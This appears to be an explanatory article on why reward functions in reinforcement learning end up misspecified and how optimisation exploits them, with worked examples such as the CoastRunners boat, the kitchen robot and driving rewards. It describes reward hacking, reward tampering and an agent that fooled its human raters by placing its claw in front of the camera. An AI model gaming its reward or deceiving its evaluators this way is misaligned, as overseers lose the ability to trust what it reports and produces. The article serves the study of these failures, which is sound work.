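# Why reward misspecification arises in reinforcement learning, and why optimisation exploits it

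## What does it mean for a reward function to be misspecified?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a sequence of decisions. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. The rule that computes the reward is the reward function. A training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, but nobody supplies the right decision at each point. Developers have used these methods to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, controllers for robots and for the plasma in fusion reactors, and language models that solve problems in mathematics and programming.

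A reward function is misspecified when it assigns a higher total reward to one behaviour than to another the designers would prefer. Training can then increase the reward while making the system worse at the intended task.

### States, actions and returns

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that has to tidy a kitchen. At any moment the kitchen is in some state, for example with the mug on the table, the cupboard shut and the robot by the door. The robot takes an action, such as gripping the mug or rolling forward, and the kitchen passes into a new state. The reward function assigns a number to that step, perhaps a positive one when the mug reaches the sink and a negative one when the mug breaks. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability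 of each action in each state, and training adjusts it. The environment is everything the policy has to deal with, from the furniture to the laws of physics. The agent is whatever acts according to the policy, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

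G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is any reward given before the agent's first step, r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, gives the discount factor two roles. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite when a task has no last step, and it makes the agent prefer to reach rewards sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at each step. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ at 0.95 therefore has an effective horizon of about 20 steps, or two seconds, and a reward ten seconds away is worth less than a hundredth of the same reward now. The discount factor is part of how the task is specified, and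 a badly chosen one can spoil an otherwise sound reward function.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, the reward function, the starting states and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, we compare policies by their expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

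A policy is therefore optimal only relative to the reward function in the MDP, and the definition does not include the designers' intentions. Replacing that function may make a different policy optimal in the same kitchen.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is the reward function that would express exactly what the designers want. For the kitchen, it would have to cover every object and its proper place, breakages, spills, the cat, and much else that nobody has written down. Developers therefore usually train on a proxy reward, a substitute they can compute. Dharna and colleagues suggest the amount of visible clutter as a proxy. A robot that minimises visible clutter may put things away or hide them under the table.

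The proxy reward and the true reward can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose five items are lying around, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 whenever an item leaves the camera's view. A careful policy carries each item to the right cupboard in four steps, while a hiding policy pushes each item under the table in one. Without discounting, both policies have a proxy return of 5. With γ = 0.99, the careful policy has a proxy return of 4.44, and the hiding policy has a higher one, 4.85, because hiding is quicker. A true reward of 1 for each item in its proper place would give the careful policy the same return of 4.44 and the hiding policy a return of 0.

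*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines misspecification as the proxy's failure to preserve the true reward's preference ordering. A proxy that is always double the true reward still ranks every policy correctly, so the difference in values does no harm. But a proxy can match the true reward in every situation its designers have examined and still be misspecified, because it may rank two policies they never considered in the wrong order.

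*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as a trained agent performing well according to the proxy and poorly according to the true reward. The behaviour that the proxy rewards too highly, here sweeping things under the table, is called an exploit. Misspecification is a property of the reward functions in a given environment, whereas reward hacking is a property of a trained policy, so misspecification can exist without reward hacking. If the robot never tries the space under the table during training, it may tidy properly despite the misspecified reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* likewise notes that knowing a pair of reward functions is formally "hackable" is not enough to determine whether training will produce a good or bad policy.

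Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" more loosely, for any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. Read literally, this definition includes many harmless surprises. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that onlookers suspected an operator's error, and it went on to win the game. Nobody had intended that move, but the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. The true reward is therefore a better test for reward hacking than surprise.

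### Succeeding at the wrong objective

Most of machine learning describes training as minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a system is doing. Reinforcement learning fits this description if we define the loss as minus the expected return, L(π) = −J(π), so that the policy with the highest return has the lowest loss. In the kitchen example, hiding has a loss of −4.85, which is lower than the −4.44 for careful tidying. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that researchers in planning and search usually minimise costs, while those in reinforcement learning maximise rewards, and that negating the reward function turns either problem into the other.

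The change of sign helps with diagnosis. People often picture a loss as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the policy's parameters and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill and may stop in a hollow that is not the deepest one, a local minimum, in which case the remedy is a better training method. It may also reach the deepest point, the global minimum, and produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In that case the optimiser has succeeded but the objective was wrong, so a better optimiser would only have produced the same behaviour sooner.

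The two cases can look alike from outside, since the kitchen is a mess in both. One way to tell them apart is to work out how the intended behaviour would have scored on the proxy. If it would have scored higher than the trained policy, the optimiser failed to find a higher-scoring policy. If it would have scored lower, the fault lies in the proxy, not the optimiser.

### The boat race

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an article on experiments with Universe, the company's software for training agents on games. Most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course.

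The researchers used the score as the reward. They assumed that it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its loop to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

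The human score is a fair measure of the intended behaviour because, as OpenAI pointed out, the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. The article also states that circling earned a higher score than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way, which matters more for the diagnosis. It means that the proxy ranks the exploit above the intended behaviour, so better training on the same reward would not have sent the boat to the finish line. OpenAI did not show that circling the lagoon earned the highest possible score, and another loop may earn more, but the diagnosis only requires that circling score higher than finishing.

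DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and says that this reward changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. Dharna and colleagues emphasise the role of the environment. The agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had contained no lagoon. They conclude that one cannot judge a reward function without considering its environment. The two explanations are compatible, because points for targets are a reasonable way to guide a boat round a course if each target can be hit only once, but they can reward circling if the targets reappear.

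*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes a miniature boat race on a five-by-five board. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes how it works. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The environment also keeps a true return, hidden from the agent, which rises with each clockwise move round the track and falls with each counter-clockwise one. An agent that steps off an arrow tile and back on again loses 2 points for the moves and gains 3, and it can repeat this net gain of 1 until the episode ends. Its true return stays at zero. The 2026 paper reports that ten agents trained on the true return behaved well, while an agent trained only on the visible points discovered the exploit by itself.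 Since the track was the same in both cases and the reward was different, this is strong evidence that the reward was responsible.

### Three other failures

Misspecification is easy to confuse with other training failures. The simplest of these is an optimiser too weak for the task. In NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, a program can easily detect when a player reaches the ultimate goal, but players reach it so rarely that, as Dharna and colleagues explain, an agent rewarded only for that goal has nothing to learn from. The agent plays badly even though its reward is correct.

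An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct throughout training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that always knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The reward function was not misspecified, because it only ever rewarded the right order. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also distinguishes this failure from misspecification, since it can occur even when the reward function is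 perfect.

The reward can be used to tell the two failures apart. An agent that follows the wrong bot scores very badly on the reward it was trained on, so anyone monitoring that reward would notice the problem, whereas the boat in the lagoon scored very well throughout. Both failures can occur in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, if designers specify the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from that specification.

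Reward tampering occurs when an agent alters the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the file where a program stores its score. The boat did not do this, because the game counted every target correctly. The problem was that hitting targets added to the score at all. Writers classify tampering differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, lists manipulation of the environment in which a program runs as a mechanism of reward hacking.

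### Where the mismatch enters

A mismatch between proxy and true reward can enter through the reward function, the environment or the grader. "Visible clutter" is a fault in the reward function, because the rule measures the wrong quantity. A fault in the environment is harder to see, because the rule itself can seem right. Suppose the designers give a reward of 1 whenever an item enters its proper cupboard. If the robot can open the cupboard, take the mug out and put it back, it gets another 1 each time, much as the boat did with its returning targets. The designers could fix this by rewarding only the first placement, which changes the reward, or by fitting a lock, which changes the environment. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of fault fuzzy because the reward and the constraints of the environment jointly specify the task.

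The grader matters most for language models. Here the prompt is the state and, in the simplest case, the model's answer is a single action. No game supplies a score, so developers have to provide a grader that takes the answer and returns a number. The grader may be a reward model (a network trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is), a set of unit tests, a program that checks the final answer, or another language model acting as judge. A grader can be wrong even when the designers have chosen the right quantity. For example, they may reasonably choose to reward how tidy a person would call the kitchen, but a network that scores this from photographs may still be inaccurate for rooms unlike any in its training data.

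*EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes several mechanisms of reward hacking, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting a test suite and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The distinction matters in practice because a fix for one does not fix the others. Retraining a reward model does not add the hard cases missing from a test suite, and adding those cases helps little if the agent can edit the tests.

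## Why do designers end up with a proxy instead of the reward they mean?

The designers of the kitchen robot know what a tidy kitchen is, yet they base the reward on visible clutter. They may have no way to measure tidiness at every step. They also have to weigh tidiness against speed and breakages in a single number, and they can test the result only in the kitchens they have. Some aims also do not fit the mathematical form a reward function must take.

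### The aim is too costly to measure

Training needs a reward for every step, or at least every episode. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to base the reward on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. No user will do that for every training example, so the designers base it on something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

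Similarly, engineers who care about users' well-being optimise recommender systems for clicks or watch-time because well-being is hard to measure, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) point out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The paper cites earlier research reporting that YouTube overemphasised watch-time and harmed user satisfaction.

Sometimes designers can measure the aim exactly, but only at the end, as when a self-driving car either reaches its destination or doesn't. A reward that comes once per trip gives a learning algorithm little guidance, so designers add shaping rewards along the way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found shaping in at least 13 of them, such as rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty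 for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking to six general causes. One is partial observation. If the office robot's reward depends on the messes it sees, it can score well by closing its eyes. Another is abstraction, since a neural network usually has to learn a concept such as "clean", and it may give absurdly high scores to a few strange inputs. A third is Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A designer might notice that a robot's success correlates with how much bleach it uses and reward bleach use, but the robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. A fourth is feedback loops. An advertising system that prints popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks are a poor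 guide to which ones are useful. The fifth is complexity, because a more complicated agent has more strategies available and one of them is more likely to exploit a flaw. Finally, some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent that can reach the device can tamper with it.

They use this list to argue against blaming bad reward functions on incompetent designers. Their cases were mostly thought experiments, but later studies of reward functions that specialists actually wrote support their argument.

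### Several aims, one number

Knox and colleagues list what a reward for driving should cover: progress towards the destination, time spent, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to put a number on each and combine them, usually as a weighted sum. The right weights may differ between regions, manufacturers and passengers.

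Pan and colleagues sort the errors that result into three kinds, which they illustrate with road traffic:

| Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It contains the right quantities with the wrong weights | The true reward combines commuting time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, and the proxy penalises acceleration too little |
| Ontological | It captures the same concept through a different quantity | The proxy treats congestion as low average speed, while the true reward treats it as long commutes |
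| Scope | It covers only some places or times | A city monitors speed only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets |

Of the nine proxies they built for their experiments, four are misweighted, four are ontological errors and one is an error of scope. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. One proxy for managing an epidemic leaves out the political cost of restrictions. They classify this as an ontological error, but one could equally call it misweighting, with the political cost given a weight of zero. Measuring visible clutter in the kitchen can be read as an error of scope, because it counts only the items within the camera's view.

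A single number can lose information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the reward as a lossy compression of what people value, which gives different behaviours the same score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that compression does not by itself make hacking inevitable, since one score can still rank the outcomes of a particular task correctly. However, this requires the right weights, which are hard to choose by intuition.

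In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for leaving the car parked and −50 for a crash. Although the crash penalty looks severe at five times the value of a trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above leaving the car parked. Driving and parking break even at one crash in six trips. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. To move the break-even point to one crash every 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of about 100,000.

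Knox and colleagues made this kind of calculation for rewards in the research literature. They studied ten of the 19 publications closely and asked their authors for missing details. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave a higher return to a car that drives halfway and crashes than to one that stays parked. Even the strictest of the nine ranked driving above staying parked for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

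These comparisons come from a set of eight sanity checks:

| Check | What it looks for | Result for driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that they preserve the best policy | 13 of 19 publications use shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
| Preference order | Pairs of trips that the reward and people rank differently | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
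| Risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 tolerate at least a drunk teenager's crash rate |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case; one car kept to the middle of the track at the cost of a better line |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term in the reward | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
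| Trial-and-error design | Tuning of the reward to improve an agent's results | 8 of 8 research teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits details such as the discount factor or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 publications |

A reward that fails any of the checks from unsafe shaping to learnable loopholes has a fault. Failing any of the other checks is a warning.

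The results show how the rewards rank trips, not whether training produced dangerous cars. The calculation ignores discounting, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But a rough estimate of teenage drunk driving is accurate enough because the gap is 2,000-fold.

One reasonable defence of small crash penalties is that an algorithm crashes often when it starts learning, so under a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive at all and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The defence still explains how a faulty weight can survive in a specialist's reward. The same number has to describe the task and make learning work, and designers notice at once when learning fails but may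 not notice when the number misdescribes the task.

### Testing only on the situations to hand

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward by trial and error for an hour.

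The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent could move, eat or drink. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The aim was to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct answer was to give 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The algorithms on offer could learn from that reward, but 97 percent of the participants added shaping anyway.

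Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the right optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The corners changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, but each participant tried only about four rewards, so some may never have seen the hardest layout. Overall, 53 percent of the experts submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, even though they understood it.

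The main cause was that most participants (83 percent) misunderstood reward as a rating of how good it is to be in each state, although an agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. These numbers rank the states sensibly, but the optimal policy under them is to drink forever and never eat. If the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns after ten steps, which is the average, walking to the food yields 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, one meal yields 1 and the thirsty walk back loses 9. That gives a total of −5.3 over 19 steps, whereas staying at the water for 19 steps gives 5.7.

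Booth and colleagues also found that designers fit rewards to the algorithm they are using. The researchers retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one algorithm. The researchers separately ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order. Good behaviour in one training set-up is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right.

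If the difficulty lies in turning preferences into numbers, a tool that compares a reward function with a person's preferences should help. Muslimani and colleagues built one that takes a person's ranking of some possible outcomes and measures how well it agrees with the ranking implied by the reward function, on a scale from −1 to 1. They tested it with 11 practitioners on the same hunger-and-thirst task. Practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies 41 percent more often when they had access to the score. The result is consistent with this explanation, though the group was small.

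Language models can now run the trial-and-error loop, writing reward code, training policies and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots, scoring the policies with the hand-written reference reward that comes with each simulator. When a humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written controllers, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well, so the fault lay in the reference reward rather than the training.

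#### Inverse reward design

Tests can catch a fault only in the situations they cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. It works well in every place she has in mind, but she never considered lava. Because her reward doesn't penalise lava, the robot drives straight through it.

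Their remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and only for the environments she designed it for. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good results in training:

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true return that a robot following the proxy would earn in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy Alice wrote. The training environment contains no lava, so V is the same whether the true reward for lava is −100, 0 or 100. Alice's choice therefore gives information about grass and dirt but none about lava, and the robot should be exactly as unsure about lava as before.

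To handle this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot judge each route by the lowest score any plausible reward function gives it, which sends the robot around the lava. In their simulations, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the proxy literally. The method still helped when the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 raw sensor readings per square. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the terrain types Alice knew, because the labels are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings, which made the true reward harder to infer.

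A robot using this method avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also requires solving a planning problem many times, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can detect. But it does identify Alice's error, which was to apply a reward that was adequate for lawns and paths elsewhere.

More varied tests help only if the designer can guess which ones matter. The 2021 paper *Assisted Robust Reward Design* searches for environments that would reveal the most about a reward's faults, and it reports a crash on a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars. Some of the most revealing environments were easy by standard measures of difficulty.

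### Aims that no reward on states and actions can express

Designers can also end up with a proxy because no correct reward of the usual kind, a Markov reward, exists for the task. A Markov reward depends only on the current step: the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward captures certain tasks. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

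A still smaller task follows the same pattern as their two-state example. A robot cleans the kitchen and the bathroom in turn, and in each room it picks up a red or a blue cloth. The owner does not mind which colour goes where, provided the two rooms never share a cloth. Let k stand for the reward in the kitchen and b for the reward in the bathroom. Whatever four numbers the designer chooses,

(k_red + b_blue) + (k_blue + b_red) = (k_red + b_red) + (k_blue + b_blue)

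The left side adds the scores of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, but it never is. Discounting does not change this, because it scales the bathroom rewards equally in all four policies.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task in a given environment or establishes that none exists. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. They also prove that a task may have a correct reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is correct in all of them, which bears on Alice's problem.

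Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply by working out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. The reward hypothesis is the claim that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward for it exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

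- Completeness: any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse prospect there is always a gamble exactly as good as any prospect in the middle.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so it cannot reverse the preference.

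The owner's preferences about cloths violate the last axiom because the colour used in the kitchen changes which colour the owner prefers in the bathroom. The owner prefers blue after red, and red after blue. A simple fix is to include the colour of the last cloth in the state and penalise a repeat. A reward can then capture the task, but the state is larger.

Goals with a hard limit are more troublesome. Suppose a delivery firm wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 1 unit of fuel a day on average. Plan A earns 5 a day and uses 1 unit, and plan B earns 10 and uses 2, so the firm must choose A. If the depot closes on half of all days, plan A earns 2.5 and uses 0.5 on average, and plan B earns 5 and uses 1, so the firm should switch to B. Mixing both plans with the same idle days reverses the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained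 goals can also violate continuity.

One may conclude that the firm's goal is irrational or that the reward framework is too narrow. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the more practical lesson that designers should know what they give up when they write down a Markov reward. Doing so forces the goal to obey the axioms, which excludes aims that people regard as incomparable. By contrast, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward always exists if the goal is one particular deterministic policy, since the designer can give 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer would already have to know the right action in every state, so the agent would have nothing left to learn.

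These limits probably account for few of the documented failures. In the hunger-and-thirst task, a correct Markov reward fits in one line, but most of the experts submitted a wrong one.

### Learning the reward from people

If people are bad at writing rewards but fairly good at judging results, designers can instead collect human judgements and train a reward model on them. They then don't have to guess weights, and according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), this avoids the most obvious errors. But the proxy is now the model's prediction of a human judgement, and either the judgement or the prediction can be wrong.

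People can judge only what they can see. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an early experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched videos of simulated robots and judged how well each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, but at 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Success on the assistive and humanoid tasks often depends on force or speed, which are hard to judge from a video. One policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more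 than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

Raters also disagree about what they want. In the same study, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that ranking outputs instead of scoring them loses further information, because a ranking does not record whether the best answer was slightly better or far better than the next. A model trained on rankings has to estimate the size of those gaps.

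Even with perfect raters, the model learns from a limited number of examples and may pick up features that merely accompany good answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this with a simple formula:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that people would really find the answer acceptable, s measures a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α measures how closely the reward model tracks q. If the spurious feature is a confident tone and α is 0.7, a good, cautious answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.62, while a worse but confident answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 gets 0.69. Nobody would notice this error in data where better answers also tend to sound more confident, because q and s would favour the same answers.

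This is Alice's problem again, with example answers in place of lawns and paths. The judgements are evidence about the kinds of output that people judged, but training a policy on the reward model leads it to produce other kinds. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still yield a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because of this shift. It also proves that a sufficiently low expected error rules out a large shortfall, so better data and better models can narrow the gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for learned rewards, likewise held that a better reward model could in principle stop an agent from gaming it. The agenda described whether this can work in practice as arguably one of the biggest open questions about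 the approach, and possibly its greatest weakness.

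## How does the design of an environment make the wrong behaviour pay?

The policy that gets the most reward depends on the environment as well as the reward function. The environment determines how often a rewarded step can recur, when the episode ends, what the agent can do and sense, and what the simulated physics allows. A designer can therefore assign a sensible reward to each event and still specify the wrong task.

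### Rewards that the agent can collect again

Suppose a game pays 10 for finishing, which takes four steps and ends the episode. The game also contains a four-step loop that pays 1 each time round, for ever. Finishing is worth 10γ⁴, and looping is worth

γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁴)

Looping is worth more than finishing when 1 / (1 − γ⁴) is greater than 10, which means γ⁴ is above 0.9 and γ is above about 0.974. With γ at 0.95, finishing is worth 8.1 and looping 4.4. With γ at 0.99, finishing is worth 9.6 and looping 24.4. A designer who raises γ past this threshold so that the agent will plan further ahead makes looping the best policy without changing the reward.

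The length of a time step matters in the same way. At γ = 0.98, looping has the higher return, because 0.98⁴ is 0.92. If the designer lets the agent act twice as often, finishing and looping each take eight steps instead of four, and finishing has the higher return, because 0.98⁸ is 0.85.

If the finish is 60 steps away, its reward of 10 is discounted to 10γ⁶⁰, and no discount factor γ makes that larger than the value of the loop. A low γ shrinks the finish reward to almost nothing, and a high γ lets the loop's rewards add up. A time limit doesn't help either, because an agent with enough time to finish also has enough time for 15 loops. The designer has to reward the loop only once or give a much larger reward for finishing.

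The boat in CoastRunners found a loop of this kind, and agents have found them in other games. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public catalogue compiled by Victoria Krakovna, lists an agent in Elevator Action that stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first enemy for a small reward. In Qbert, a program jumped off a cliff to lure an opponent after it. This earned enough points for an extra life, so the program could repeat the trick indefinitely. Most entries are one-line summaries, and people submitted them because something had gone wrong, so they show that such loops exist in real games but not how common they are.

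### Endings that are worth more than the goal

Designers often subtract a small amount of reward at each step so that the agent will hurry. Suppose each step subtracts 1, reaching the goal 15 steps away adds 10, and crashing at step 2 ends the episode and subtracts a further 2. Without discounting, reaching the goal totals 10 − 15 = −5, while crashing totals −2 − 2 = −4, so the best policy is to crash.

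The same rewards produce the right behaviour when the agent starts closer to the goal. An agent that starts 13 steps away gets −3 for reaching the goal, which is better than −4. A designer who tests only nearby starting positions will see the agent behave well and conclude that the reward is right.

This happens because the end of an episode is implicitly worth zero, so an agent gains by stopping when every step has a negative reward and by carrying on when every step has a positive one. In a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, because they all gain equally. If episodes can end, it can reverse the ranking. In the example, adding 1 to each step's reward gives 10 for reaching the goal and −2 for crashing, which is the right order. Adding 2 makes the reward for each ordinary step 1, so the agent does best by wandering about and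 never reaching the goal.

The sign of the reward can distort results even when nobody chose it deliberately. In one form of imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert, and the agent's reward is log D. Because D lies between 0 and 1, the reward is never positive. Even if the classifier can't tell the agent from the expert and gives D = 0.5, the agent loses 0.69 on each step, so it does better by ending the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias, and it calls the opposite effect, caused by always-positive rewards, survival bias. When a task has several endings and only some count as success, a negative reward favours the quickest, whether or not it is a success.

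*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, isolates the effect with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In one version every reward is +1, and in the other every reward is −1. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when the rewards are negative and badly when they are positive, though it has learned nothing about either version. A good score on a single task may therefore reflect a bias that suits that task. If a robot's episode ends when it falls, for instance, a reward that is always positive will encourage it to stay upright, whatever else the algorithm has learned.

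The catalogue includes a Road Runner agent that killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2, and a program that paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

### Time limits

Most training runs cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons. The limit may be part of the task, as in a match of fixed length, or designers may want the agent to continue indefinitely but restart it only to give it more varied experience. If designers in the second case treat the cut-off as a real ending, they train the agent for a task they did not intend.

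One published example has two states. In state A the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. With a limit of ten steps, the best policy is to wait nine steps and jump on the tenth, because the episode ends before the trap gives any penalty. This policy is correct if nothing after the tenth step matters, but if the designer wanted the agent to stay out of the trap permanently, the time limit has made the wrong behaviour optimal.

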